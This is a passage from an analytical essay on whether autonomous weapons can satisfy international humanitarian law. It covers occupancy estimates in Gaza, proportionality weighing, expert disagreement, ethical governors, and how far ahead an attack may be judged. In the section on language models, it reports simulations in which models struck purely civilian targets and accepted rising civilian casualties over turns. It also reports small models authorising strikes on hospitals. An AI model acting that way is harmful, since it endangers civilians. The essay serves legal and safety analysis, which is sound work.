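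The American method includes a technique for moving targets that might suit autonomous weapons. Analysts may draw the hazard radius around the houses along a route, instead of around the target, to mark the stretches where a strike would endanger those houses. A weapon could store this map and hold fire in the marked areas. The map would protect fixed buildings but not a bus that overtook the target on an unmarked stretch. The ICRC argues that not knowing the place and time of a strike significantly limits the user's ability to forecast civilian harm, which depends heavily on both.

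Warning civilians before a strike can reduce the harm that an estimate predicts. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, compares two Israeli strikes on Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In 2014, officers telephoned neighbours and dropped a small warning projectile on the house before bombing it. Nobody died, but al-Najjar also escaped. In October 2023 there was no warning, and according to his brother the strike killed al-Najjar and 20 members of his extended family.

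### Occupancy estimates in Gaza

The war in Gaza produced the best-documented attempt to estimate occupancy on a large scale. According to 17 soldiers and officials whom the New York Times interviewed, Israeli intelligence officers routinely used a simple statistical model when they lacked better data. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most of them the size of a few city blocks. It compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each sector with prewar levels to estimate what share of the residents remained. Officers then usually assumed that people had left a particular building at the same rate:

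estimated occupants = prewar residents × estimated share of the sector's residents who remain.

In an example from Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, a building that once housed ten people would count as holding five if half the neighbourhood had left.

This method can give the right total for a neighbourhood but the wrong number for every building in it. Suppose 20 houses had ten residents each and half of the 200 people have left. The model estimates five people per house. If the remaining 100 have gathered in five houses, each of those holds 20 people and the other 15 houses are empty. An attacker who strikes a house because a militant seems to be at home will tend to pick an occupied one, where the true number is four times the estimate. Three officers told the newspaper that the model ignored people's tendency to cluster in wartime.

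Power cuts can add to the error. If half of those who stayed could not charge their phones, phone use in the example would fall to a quarter of its prewar level. The estimate would drop to 2.5 people per house, an eighth of the number in the crowded houses. Phones also connect to towers in neighbouring areas, so the estimate can count people in the wrong sector.

Human Rights Watch (2024) found data that the Israeli military had published online, apparently by mistake, for the same number of blocks. The population figures matched a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not confirm exactly how the military used it, but the data resembled descriptions of the military's system for monitoring evacuations. Just Security points out that more than a quarter of Gaza's population had not been born ten years earlier.

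Just Security also asks how the model allowed for young children and for elderly or disabled people, who may not carry phones. Comparing phone use with prewar levels partly corrects for this, because these people were missing from the earlier figure too. The comparison does not help if families with young children or frail relatives were less able to leave than others, because the share of phones leaving would then be higher than the share of people leaving.

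Even an accurate estimate could be out of date by the time of the strike. Eight officers said hours often passed between the assessment and the attack. In November 2023, according to an official familiar with the case, the air force tried to kill a money changer seven hours after officers had last checked where he was and who was with him. He had left, and the strike killed two women.

Kingsley reports that from November 2023, senior American special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts that the model's assessments were catastrophically imprecise. Israeli air force analysts also urged colleagues to use more drone surveillance. The Israeli military did not address the newspaper's questions about the model, but said its methods complied with the law. It also said that the scale of the Hamas attack, the militants' use of civilian areas and the tunnel network affected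 which precautions were feasible.

The model, as described, was simple arithmetic, so its failures do not show that a more capable AI system would do as badly. A better system might combine phone signals with drone video and records of individual families. Israeli officers sometimes traced the phones of a building's known residents, which could take more than an hour. Software might do this for every building, which would reduce the error from clustering but still miss people whose phones had no power.

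Just Security compares the model with the Allies' estimate of German tank production during the Second World War. Mathematicians used serial numbers from captured and damaged tanks to estimate production at 246 a month. German records later showed 245, while intelligence reports had put it at 1,400. But the mathematicians needed only a national total, and even an accurate total does not show how many people are in one building, which an attacker needs to know.

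The legal dispute is about whether better information could feasibly have been obtained. Just Security argues that relying on the model without seeking obtainable intelligence violated the duty to take precautions, since drones could watch any part of Gaza. It expects Israel to answer that better intelligence was not feasible early in the war and that a rough estimate was better than none. That defence is plausible for an urgent strike but much weaker when officers had hours to watch a house, although even constant video might not show who was already inside.

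### Checking estimates against outcomes

A force can test its forecasts by counting the casualties afterwards. In the earlier example, 25 strikes expected to harm an average of 2.8 people each should harm about 70 in total, and chance alone would rarely push the total above 92. If families were in fact always at home, the average total would be 100, so a force that counted carefully after all 25 strikes would probably discover the error.

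The Israeli military rarely counted the civilians killed in a strike, even when it reviewed the strike, according to 11 officers involved in selecting targets. This made it almost impossible for them to assess the accuracy of the model used to forecast civilian deaths. Outside counts can't show whether the forecasts were accurate without the military's estimate for each strike. The monitoring group Airwars documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, but officers were then allowed to risk up to 20 civilian deaths in a strike, so they may have foreseen and accepted some of these deaths.

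The American method may also need recalibration. Defense Daily reports an argument that its estimates could be too high in some situations, which would block strikes out of unfounded concern for civilians, and too low in others. Comparing estimates with outcomes would help correct both errors.

According to Just Security, no treaty clearly requires reviews after a strike, though 88 states have endorsed a non-binding declaration that supports tracking civilian casualties. The Pentagon's plan for reducing civilian harm required such data, but the Pentagon has since made deep cuts to that work. Counting is also difficult because bodies may lie under rubble, investigators may be unable to reach the site, and illness from a failed water supply may appear only weeks later. A munition that explodes on impact does not record this harm, so software can learn from its errors only if people collect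 the results.

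## Weighing civilian harm against military advantage

Whether civilian harm would be excessive depends on the military advantage expected from the attack, so even an accurate forecast of the harm does not settle the question. In the earlier example, analysts expected three casualties in a block of flats beside the target. That might be acceptable if the target were the headquarters directing an offensive, and excessive if it were one parked lorry.

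### Two quantities without a common unit

An article on Lawfare, a website about national security law, expresses the test as an inequality in which the expected civilian harm must not exceed the anticipated military advantage. It then points out that the two values have no common unit. The harm consists of dead and injured people and damaged buildings, while the advantage might be a silenced radar or a captured hill.

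To compare them by calculation, an army would need an exchange rate. If *H* is the expected harm and *A* is the advantage on some scale, the test becomes

*H* ≤ *k* × *A*,

where *k* is the harm that one unit of advantage can justify. Suppose two armies both score a radar at 10. An army that sets *k* at 0.3 would accept three casualties, and an army that sets it at 1 would accept ten. The treaty provides neither a scale for *A* nor a value for *k*.

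Noll (2013), in *Analogy at War*, argues that proportionality presupposes a third element to which both civilian losses and military advantage can be related. Lives saved by ending the war sooner would be hard to use as this element, because that benefit is distant and speculative and the treaty counts only "concrete and direct" advantage.

Civilian harm is also hard to weigh, because it combines deaths, injuries and damage to property. An attacker may have to decide how a destroyed bakery compares with two broken legs before comparing either with the military advantage. A Chatham House paper on proportionality (2018) treats the weight of the harm separately from whether it was foreseeable.

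Some cases are easy even without a common unit. A committee reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Its *Final Report to the Prosecutor*, from 2000, gives two examples. An army may not bomb a refugee camp whose only military significance is that people there knit socks for soldiers. An ammunition dump is not immune from attack just because a farmer is ploughing nearby. A machine could probably judge both cases correctly, but many cases fall between them and are harder to judge.

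### The plan behind the advantage

The value of destroying a target depends on what the attacker is trying to achieve. The Lieber Institute's *An Operational Perspective of Military Advantage and Proportionality* explains that commanders consider how an attack would support their operations, decide how much weight that advantage deserves, and compare it with the expected collateral damage.

Suppose a commander sends a weapon at noon to destroy a bridge before enemy reinforcements can cross it. By two o'clock the battle is over, and the commander wants to use the bridge. The bridge looks the same to the weapon's sensors, but destroying it would now harm the commander's plan, so no civilian death could be justified. Without a radio link, the commander would have no way to update the weapon.

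The relevant plan may also be much larger than one strike. When they joined Additional Protocol I, several states declared that they would assess the advantage of an attack as a whole rather than of its isolated parts. The committee on the NATO campaign reasoned similarly about the bombing of Serbia's state broadcaster in Belgrade, which killed an estimated 10 to 17 people. Broadcasting reportedly resumed within hours, so the strike achieved little by itself, but the committee treated it as part of an integrated attack on the Yugoslav command network. Assuming that the station was a lawful target, the committee found that the deaths did not appear clearly disproportionate.

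Other strikes can change the value of a target too. Suppose an air-defence network has four radars and stops working when it loses any two. An army launches four munitions, one at each radar, and each may cause up to three civilian casualties. If the munitions cannot communicate, all four may strike and cause up to 12 casualties, although two strikes and up to six casualties would have been enough. The target values set at launch would be wrong by the time the third munition arrived, because the network would already have stopped working.

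### The reasonable commander

With no formula to apply, international judges have asked what a reasonable person would have concluded. Stanislav Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. In its 2003 judgment against him, the ICTY asked whether "a reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, who made reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. This test excludes hindsight, but it also stops commanders from using avoidable ignorance as an excuse.

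The judges applied the test to the shelling of a football match that soldiers were attending. They concluded that even if the gunners had aimed at the soldiers, attacking a crowd of about 200 people, including many children, would clearly have been disproportionate. They did not need to calculate how many deaths the soldiers' presence could have justified.

In closer cases, reasonable people may differ. The committee on the NATO bombing doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would assign the same relative values to military advantage and civilian injury, or that commanders with different doctrines, combat experience or national military histories would always agree. It suggested that the "reasonable military commander" should decide the relative values, and expected such commanders to agree in many clear cases.

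The standard therefore allows a range of answers, so a machine would not have to find a single correct one. Its designers would still need to know where the range ends, and the judgments contain no numerical limit.

### An experiment on expert agreement

If experienced people gave similar answers, engineers could use them to estimate the exchange rate between civilian harm and military advantage. *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) tested how reliably people apply the proportionality rule. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the participants were 289 academic experts on the law and ethics of war from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli military officers, and 960 members of the American public. They read two wartime scenarios and judged how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in each.

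The team assessed whether experts gave similar answers to the same case (convergence), varied their answers with the facts that ought to matter (sensitivity), and resisted biases (robustness).

Unlike the lay participants, the academics and officers did well on sensitivity and understood the principle in the abstract. But neither group reached a reasonable degree of convergence. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American officers. Among both academics and officers, the level of agreement differed greatly between Americans and non-Americans.

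Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, described the missing quantity, *k* in the inequality above, as a coefficient that would turn military value into a permitted number of civilian casualties. "Nobody can actually say what this number should be," he said. The team had hoped experts would help find it.

Two written scenarios are a limited test. Real commanders know much more about an operation than a scenario can convey, and they can discuss it with lawyers and intelligence officers, which might bring their answers closer together. Participants also had to answer with numbers, so people who disagreed about the limit might still have agreed that a particular attack was clearly excessive. The experiment is still the most direct evidence available on whether experts agree about how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify, and it suggests that they do not.

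*In Bello Proportionality* (2022), a philosophical follow-up, concludes that the disagreement casts serious doubt on whether the experts can give practical guidance. It proposes approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which focuses on the character of the person who decides. Amichai Cohen, a law professor at the Israel Democracy Institute, concluded that armies should concentrate on how they reach the decision and how they investigate the harm afterwards. Software could help by recording what information a commander had and when.

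### Training a machine on the answers

Suppose five officers each state the largest number of civilian deaths they would accept for the same target, and their answers are 0, 2, 5, 10 and 50. A model trained to minimise the squared error would learn the mean, 13.4, while one trained to minimise the absolute error would learn the median, 5. Choosing squared error would therefore nearly triple the number of deaths the model accepts, to more than four of the five officers would allow. Asking 5,000 officers would give a more precise mean and median, but it would not make either one the legal standard.

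The sensitivity result is more encouraging. Experts seem to know which facts should raise or lower the acceptable harm, and a machine might learn that from them. Even if it could not set the limit itself, it could then warn a commander that approving a proposed strike would mean accepting more harm for less advantage than in earlier strikes.

The human judgements used to train a model can also reflect factors irrelevant to the legal test. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine (2016)* describes an experiment in which 331 legal experts judged the proportionality of targeted killings. Their judgements responded to the relevant facts, but also correlated strongly with their ideological preferences. This does not prove that the preferences caused the judgements, but a model trained on them would reproduce the pattern either way, and its output would depend partly on the politics of whoever labelled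 the data.

Investigations of past attacks are another possible source of training data. *Outcome Bias and Expertise in Investigations under International Humanitarian Law* (Broude and Levy, 2019) explains that the law requires investigators to consider only the information available at the time of the attack. If investigators judged an attack more harshly because many people died, a model trained on their verdicts would learn to treat an unlucky outcome as evidence of poor judgement.

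### Ceilings on civilian deaths

In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch objects to replacing the qualitative judgements the law requires with statistical inference. It fears that civilian protection will decline as states come to treat probabilities as legal assessments.

Supporters of automation can reply that commanders already use numbers. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, cites two American thresholds that earlier research drew from leaked documents and testimony. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a strike expected to kill 30 civilians required approval at the highest levels. In Afghanistan in 2008, the reported figure for urban strikes was 35.

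But like the casualty cutoff in the American method, these thresholds only determined who had to approve a strike. They show that armies find numbers useful for deciding when to involve a senior official, but not that a number can settle whether the expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military advantage.

In practice, a ceiling on civilian deaths can replace judgement. The officers who described Lavender to Yuval Abraham also said that early in the Gaza war the army permitted 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant the system marked, and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander. The Israeli military said that its procedures required an individual assessment of advantage and harm for each target. If the officers' account is right, the army set the number of civilian deaths it would permit according to a militant's rank, which stood in for the military advantage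 of killing him.

A list of fixed ceilings on expected civilian deaths ignores most of what determines a strike's military advantage. With a ceiling of 20, an army could accept 19 civilian deaths to kill a lookout who posed little threat, but not 21 to stop a rocket crew about to fire on a town. A ceiling for each strike also doesn't limit the total. Fifty strikes with ten expected civilian deaths each would all be allowed, though together they would be expected to kill 500 civilians.

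Software would make these flaws worse if its designers treated the ceiling as the only constraint. Suppose one method of attack has a 90% chance of destroying the target and would probably kill two civilians. Another has a 92% chance and would probably kill 19. A program that maximises the chance of success under a ceiling of 20 civilian deaths would choose the second. The duty to minimise civilian harm would normally require the first method, so the designers would have to build that duty in separately.

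If an attack on a lawful target is expected to cause no civilian harm, the harm cannot be excessive, whatever the military advantage. An army could therefore avoid having to weigh civilian harm against military advantage by setting a ceiling of zero expected civilian harm for attacks by autonomous weapons. It would still need to forecast harm reliably, and the ceiling would rule out many attacks that the law permits.

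### Rule-based systems and formal models

In the late 2000s the American roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that sits between a robot's decision to fire and its weapon. The governor first checks a proposed attack against a list of prohibitions and obligations. It blocks any attack that would breach a prohibition or that no obligation calls for. In one demonstration, a simulated drone found enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because of the location.

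If an attack passes these checks, the governor compares weapons, aim points and release positions to find an option with less civilian harm. It then tests whether the remaining harm is acceptable given the target's military necessity. The governor receives the level of military necessity as an input, so people have to decide beforehand how much the target matters.

*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics (2020)*, a survey of the field, also notes that constraints for software to check are difficult to derive from distinction and proportionality, because both are fundamentally difficult to assess. A programmer can encode the location of a cemetery from a map, but "excessive" civilian harm has no defined threshold to encode.

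Tomasz Zurek, Jonathan Kwik and Tom van Engers have developed a formal model of a military device that checks its possible actions against international humanitarian law, including the proportionality rule. Formalising proportionality helps because it forces designers to state their assumptions and lets others test what follows from them. But any formal model that gives a definite answer needs a rule for how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify. It is possible to prove mathematically that the device follows this rule, but not that the rule is right.

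A simulation in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations (2025)* illustrates how much a proportionality assessment depends on how designers define military advantage. A team of people and AI had one hour to plan how to suppress an air-defence network without firing on it. The team repeatedly compared the advantage with the expected disruption to civilian fibre-optic connections. At first it achieved a lawful balance, but the balance was fragile when uncertainty was high. The model tied advantage partly to authority within the team, which may affect whether a plan succeeds but is a poor measure of the value of suppressing an air defence. The modelled advantage fell sharply below zero while the expected harm remained high.

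### Language models

Language models are trained on treaties, manuals and legal commentary, so programmers do not need to turn the law into explicit constraints. The models can write a plausible assessment of an attack that nobody anticipated. Researchers have tested them in several ways, but few of the tests isolate the weighing of civilian harm against military advantage.

The simplest test is to ask a model for something plainly illegal. *The Law-Following AI Framework (2025)* describes an experiment in which Mavi and colleagues gave eight models 322 prompts asking for help violating international humanitarian law, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90% of the requests, and the best refused over 98%. This is good evidence that models recognise obvious violations, but a proportionality decision usually starts with a lawful target and a request that sounds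 legitimate.

In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) set nine models a harder task. They built 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945, removed the names of countries and places, and asked the models to recommend a course of action. Three experts in military law turned the legal principles into checklists. The proportionality checklist compared expected advantage with anticipated harm, based on earlier cases. Three language models then used the checklists to score the recommendations and decided legal compliance by majority vote.

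| Type of model | Legally compliant recommendations |
|---|---|
| Closed commercial models | 85% to 92% |
| Large open models | 76% to 82% |
| Small models that run on a laptop | 31% to 39% |

Disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38% of the total. The large commercial models made subtler mistakes, sometimes misjudging proportionality when an operation had several competing objectives. The small models often authorised strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that these were protected. Models that identified more of the legal constraints also complied more often, which suggests that many violations began with a failure to identify those constraints.

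The results for small models matter most for a munition that has to carry its own computer. When the team compressed one small model to use less memory, its compliance fell from 31% to 7.5%. Even the compressed models took 17 to 20 seconds on average to decide, longer than the five seconds the team allowed for an urgent tactical decision.

These figures come from early 2026, and newer models would probably score higher. A more lasting limitation is that the scores measure agreement with the experts' checklists, and a different group of experts could have written different limits and ranked the same recommendations differently. All three models that did the scoring were also among the nine tested, which could have biased the scores towards their own style of reasoning.

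Drinkall studied how much harm models accept when given no limit. In 90 simulated crises, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each played six countries over 14 turns, choosing from 30 diplomatic and military actions. Drinkall used historical attacks to estimate the civilian casualties of each strike on a civilian or dual-use target, ranging from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city.

Llama's strikes on such targets averaged 28.4 expected casualties, and Gemini's averaged 17.6. Llama attacked a purely civilian target at least once in about two-thirds of its simulations, and Gemini in about one-sixth. An army's choice between these models would therefore affect how much civilian harm to expect from its software's strikes. Across all three models, the average harm per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

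The simulation does not show that any particular strike was disproportionate, because Drinkall assigned no value to the military advantage. Half of the available actions were attacks, which may have encouraged aggression, and all three models are now old. Still, the upward trend suggests that a model that gives an acceptable answer to a single question may accept more harm after many rounds of fighting, even if its instructions stay the same.

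*Poli-Bias (2026)* tests whether a model's answer depends on who carried out the attack. In one scenario, a 2,000-pound bomb aimed at a single suspected militant kills 106 civilians, and experts say that a more precise attack could have achieved the objective. With Saudi Arabia as the attacker and Yemenis as the victims, the model called the strike a severe violation and probably a war crime. With the countries swapped, it reached the same initial verdict, but only after questioning the factual premise. One pair of answers cannot establish a general bias, and a case this extreme shows little about how the model weighs civilian harm against military advantage. The method would reveal more in close cases, where a small preference could change the verdict.

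Some evidence suggests that models follow legal rules more strictly than people do. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) compared language models with human judges on an international war-crimes case, varying both the law and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. The models were more formalistic than the judges. In a later experiment on which American state's law should govern a damages claim, the models mostly responded to changes in the law and ignored sympathy. Neither factor influenced the 61 human judges.

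Reading a rule strictly is useful when the rule has definite content, such as a statutory cap on damages, but the word "excessive" gives a strict reader much less to follow. A model that has to decide whether eight civilian deaths are too many for an attack on one radar must take its standard for weighing deaths against military advantage from its instructions or from patterns in its training data.

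The proposals and tests differ in where the value of the advantage comes from and how it can change.

| Method | Who or what supplies the value | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Arkin's ethical governor | People who assess the target's military necessity | When they enter a new value |
| Formal model of the law | Designers, through the rules, and users, through the inputs | When someone revises the rules or inputs |
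| Ceiling on civilian deaths | Senior commanders or officials, implicitly | When they issue a new order |
| Simulation in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* | A formula that depends partly on authority | Throughout the planning hour |
| Test by Li and colleagues | Legal experts, through the scoring checklist | Not during the test |
| Simulation by Drinkall | The language model, without a stated number | Potentially at every turn |

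A value that people set before launch can reflect the commander's plan, but it may be out of date when the weapon strikes. A language model can reassess the value at any time, but may do so without information about the plan. A networked system that receives new orders could avoid both problems while it stays connected.

### Consistent answers and correct ones

A program can weigh civilian harm against military advantage in the same way throughout a war, without fatigue or anger. This consistency can seem like an advantage because people disagree about such judgements, and applying law fairly partly means treating similar cases alike. However, a program can also be consistent in permitting too much civilian harm.

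*Not Just a War Theory*, a study of American public opinion, found that Americans were less willing to accept foreign civilian deaths when a target offered less military advantage, as proportionality requires. Most would also risk some American soldiers' lives to save a larger number of foreign civilians. But their commitment to these principles was heavily biased in favour of protecting American soldiers. A model trained on such answers could pass a test of whether it responds to military advantage and still consistently give foreign civilians too little weight.

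A constant error is more serious when decisions are automated on a large scale. Suppose an army considers 1,000 strikes on targets of equal value. The forecasts range from one to ten civilian deaths per strike, with 100 strikes at each number, and the correct legal limit is four deaths per strike. A machine with a limit of six would wrongly approve the 200 strikes expected to kill five or six civilians each, or 1,100 in total.

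Suppose commanders decide instead. Half use a limit of two and half use a limit of six, and each half reviews an equal share of every kind of strike. They would wrongly approve 100 strikes, with 550 expected deaths, and wrongly refuse another 100. The commanders would make as many mistakes as the machine but launch half as many unlawful attacks.

A constant error is easier to correct once someone has found it. In the example, lowering the machine's limit from six to four would remove all 200 mistakes, while retraining hundreds of commanders would take much longer. Outside inspection would help reveal such errors. *Opinio Juris' Testing the Limits (2026)* argues that states should have to show, in a way others can understand and verify, that their use of AI targeting tools is lawful. A state could do part of this by disclosing the limits it has set and how its software behaves near them. But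 the example assumes that the correct limit is known to be four, and the experts in the 2020 experiment could not agree on such a number.

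## Judging the attack in advance and supervising the weapon

A commander can avoid leaving these judgements to a machine by making them before activating the weapon. The commander judges which strikes would be lawful, then restricts where, when and against what the weapon can strike, so that the judgement still holds when the weapon fires. A warship's close-in gun already works this way. The captain decides in advance that the gun may shoot down anything that flies at the ship fast enough, and the gun only has to detect such an object. Whether this can work for other weapons depends on how far ahead the law allows a person to judge, and on how long the judgement stays correct.

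### When an attack begins

The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to attacks, but Article 49 of Additional Protocol I does not define when an attack begins or ends. This omission hardly matters for a rifle but is very important for a loitering munition that takes off at noon, reaches its search area at one and strikes at three.

The ICRC treats each strike on a particular person or object as a separate attack that begins when someone activates the weapon. The user must therefore assess in advance every strike the weapon could make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, and allow for reasonably foreseeable changes. For example, if the weapon could hit a vehicle beside a school at four in the afternoon, the user must judge that strike before switching the weapon on in the morning.

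The ICRC reasons that people must make the legal assessments, and must do so before activation because the weapon then acts without them. It also cites a 1996 CCW protocol on mines, which applies several of the usual rules on attacks from the moment soldiers lay a mine. Boulanin and colleagues agree that activating an autonomous weapon is probably the closest equivalent to laying a mine, except perhaps for weapons that start searching only after they have flown somewhere else. They describe another approach, under which an attack begins once it directly endangers someone or something. That could be when the weapon is activated, when its software identifies a potential target, or only when it selects one.

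In *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), the United States argued that "mere activation" might not be an attack, and that a single firing might be only part of one. It compared activating an autonomous weapon to laying anti-tank mines in a mountain pass, which an army may do without knowing which tank will set them off. In the US view, the commander must still have good reason to rely on the weapon to select military objectives, and must judge beforehand that the risk to civilians from activating it is not excessive.

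Both positions therefore require a person to make a judgement when the weapon is activated, but they differ on what that person must judge. The ICRC requires every possible strike to be lawful, while the American paper refers to the overall risk from activating the weapon.

Kwik (2024), in *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack*, argues that imprecision about what counts as one attack is an underrated source of the wider dispute. If a commander must judge each attack, counting every shot as an attack rules out autonomous weapons entirely, while counting each activation as one attack lets a single judgement cover a great deal of autonomous activity. Kwik prefers to treat strikes that are close together in time and space as one attack.

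The Asser Institute (2024), where Kwik works, illustrates this with a weapon that fires seven shots at a platoon of four tanks at noon. The commander uses it again at three o'clock, and it fires six shots at four tanks guarding a city's main routes. That makes 13 attacks if each shot counts as one, eight if each target does, and two if each activation does. Kwik's method gives five, presumably because the platoon's tanks were close together and the other four were spread across the city.

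Whether the eight strikes count as one attack or several can decide whether they are lawful. Suppose destroying one tank could justify at most two civilian deaths, and one of the strikes is expected to kill six civilians and the others none. Judged alone, that strike is disproportionate. If all eight strikes are a single attack, the limit rises to 16 deaths and the strike is proportionate. The ICRC would let a commander consider strikes together only if they are related, as when several munitions attack the radars of one air-defence system.

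Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, disputes that the user can complete the legal assessment when activating the weapon. The duty to verify a target concerns the particular object that the force is about to strike, not the category it belongs to. Sari divides verification into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the object is a military objective, and confirming that the object about to be struck is the one already assessed. A commander can decide in advance that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives, but nobody can confirm that a particular source of emissions is such a radar before it has been detected.

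Sari argues that the proportionality rule also applies only once there is a specific target, because the harm and the advantage both depend on what the target is and what surrounds it. That leaves three ways to comply after activation. The weapon can send its data to a person who judges proportionality, which slows the weapon down. Software can make that judgement, though Sari considers this beyond current systems. Or designers can program the weapon to break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians or civilian objects, which severely limits its usefulness.

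Sari's reading fits the wording of Article 57, which refers to "the objectives to be attacked". But the article requires only what is feasible. The ICRC could reply that a commander who has made sure only enemy warships can trigger the weapon has already done everything feasible to verify the target. That reply is persuasive only if the commander's knowledge of the area stays accurate until the strike.

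### How an advance judgement goes stale

Suppose a drone crew confirms at noon that an area contains no civilians, and the commander activates a weapon there. Civilians then enter at random, at an average rate of 0.2 an hour, or one every five hours. After *T* hours, the chance that at least one has entered is

1 − e^(−0.2*T*).

This is about 5% after 15 minutes, 18% after one hour and 70% after six hours. The crew checked just as carefully in every case, but a strike at six in the evening would rely on a finding that had probably become untrue long before.

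For any arrival rate *λ*, the chance reaches a chosen level *r* after time *T* = −ln(1 − *r*) / *λ*. The table applies both formulas to three places, with rates chosen only for illustration.

| Place | Arrivals per hour | Chance of an arrival within 15 minutes | Chance within 6 hours | Time until the chance reaches 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea | 0.002 | 0.05% | 1% | 26 hours |
| Quiet countryside | 0.2 | 5% | 70% | 15 minutes |
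| Town | 20 | 99% | Almost 100% | 9 seconds |

The chance that a civilian enters the area is different from the chance that the weapon harms someone. A civilian who enters may leave again or never go near a target, while a single arrival could be a bus carrying 40 people. Real arrivals are also less random than the formula assumes, because people come when a market opens, a curfew ends or an army orders them out of the next town. A commander who knows that the market opens at seven can end the mission at six, but if the commander hasn't asked about such events, the forecast may be much worse than the formula suggests.

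Other facts can change too. The enemy may return a requisitioned truck to its owner, or the commander may no longer want a bridge destroyed. If such changes occur independently at a combined rate of 0.1 an hour, the total rate rises to 0.3 an hour, and the chance that the original judgement no longer holds after six hours rises from 70% to 83%.

Boulanin and colleagues found that most states avoid a fixed rule on how far ahead a person may judge an attack. The prevailing view is that the judgement must be closer in time to the strike where the surroundings change faster or civilians are more likely to be present. An addendum to the 2019 report of the CCW GGE, the group of government experts that holds the Geneva talks, records a view that human judgement must be close in time to the attack to be meaningful. The table shows that no single time limit would suit every case, since fifteen minutes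 is far too long in the town but shorter than necessary at sea.

### Limits on time, area, targets and strikes

A limit on duration reduces *T*, and a limit on area reduces the arrival rate. If that rate is proportional to area, searching ten square kilometres for 15 minutes carries the same risk as searching two and a half square kilometres for an hour, so a commander can trade one limit against the other.

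A limit on target types reduces the share of arrivals that could trigger a strike. If a quarter of the arrivals in the countryside are trucks that fit the target profile, there is a 26% chance that at least one enters within six hours. With a profile for tanks, the chance would be close to zero. But the choice of profile doesn't protect a cyclist who is passing a tank when the weapon strikes it. For that reason, the ICRC wants states to confine autonomous weapons to places without civilians as well as to objects that are military by nature.

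Limiting the number of strikes reduces the harm that a commander's misunderstanding can cause, though not the chance of one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the commander has misunderstood the situation, and that every strike would then hit a civilian vehicle. A weapon that stops after one strike would hit 0.1 civilian vehicles on average, while a weapon that makes 20 strikes would hit two. Stopping after one strike also gives someone a chance to discover the misunderstanding before the weapon causes more harm.

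Sari analyses two Israeli munitions that show how the limits interact. One, the Harpy, is a loitering munition that homes in on air-defence radar emissions. It can search for about two and a half hours, and in the countryside example there is a 39% chance that a civilian arrives in that time. But a civilian car does not emit radar signals like an air-defence battery, so the main danger is to people near a real radar.

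The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb that recognises targets from camera images. In ordinary use, the operator assigns a target to each bomb. Sari considers a hypothetical version that searches an area for several kinds of vehicle, which it recognises by learned visual features. Given the same search time and area as the Harpy, this version would depend much more on whether civilian vehicles look like its targets.

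All four limits are easier to set at sea. A ship travelling at 20 knots covers about nine kilometres in 15 minutes. If a commander's radar shows no civilian ship in the weapon's area or within ten kilometres of it, no ship of that speed can enter during the next 15 minutes, which gives the commander something close to a guarantee instead of a probability. In a town, people are already inside the buildings and can walk into the street within seconds, so there is no empty zone around the area to monitor. The advantage at sea depends on open water, since a busy strait or harbour is more like a town.

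States have written such limits into treaties before. A 1907 convention banned unanchored contact mines at sea unless they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them. The 1996 protocol requires armies to fence or monitor certain minefields, or to use mines that stop working after a set time. The 2008 ban on cluster munitions exempts some weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition is designed to detect and engage a single object and can destroy and deactivate itself. States can therefore agree on numerical limits for time and quantity, but the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines suggests that such limits may not be enough.

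### The duty to cancel or suspend

The duty to cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful is hard to meet when the weapon is out of contact. Suppose a commander activates a weapon at noon and learns at one o'clock that families are fleeing towards its search area. The earlier judgement that the attack would be lawful no longer holds, but the commander can order the weapon to stop only if the radio link is working.

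Some states and experts conclude that a person must supervise the weapon and be able to intervene. Others, according to Boulanin and colleagues, object that this requirement could outlaw "fire and forget" missiles, which nobody can recall after launch. These objectors argue that the duty extends only to what is feasible at the time, and that an automated air-defence system may sometimes be better able than a person to take precautions.

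The missile comparison is strong for short flights but weak for long ones. In the countryside example, the chance that a civilian enters the area during a two-minute flight is 0.7%, about a hundredth of the chance over six hours. A force that accepts being unable to recall a weapon for two minutes therefore still has to justify being unable to recall one for six hours.

The ICRC wants designers to let users monitor an autonomous weapon and deactivate it in time. Where that is impossible, it wants the weapon to destroy or neutralise itself, with a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves its military purpose. A simple timer would work without a radio, but it could not respond to news about the families. The Harpy breaks off its dive if the radar stops emitting, but that is the only kind of event its designers built it to respond to.

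Another design would let the weapon strike only if it had received a signal from its user within the last five minutes. If someone watched the area throughout and stopped sending the signal when a civilian appeared, the weapon could strike for at most five minutes after that. But the enemy could disarm the weapon by jamming the signal, and resistance to jamming is one of the main reasons armies want autonomous weapons.

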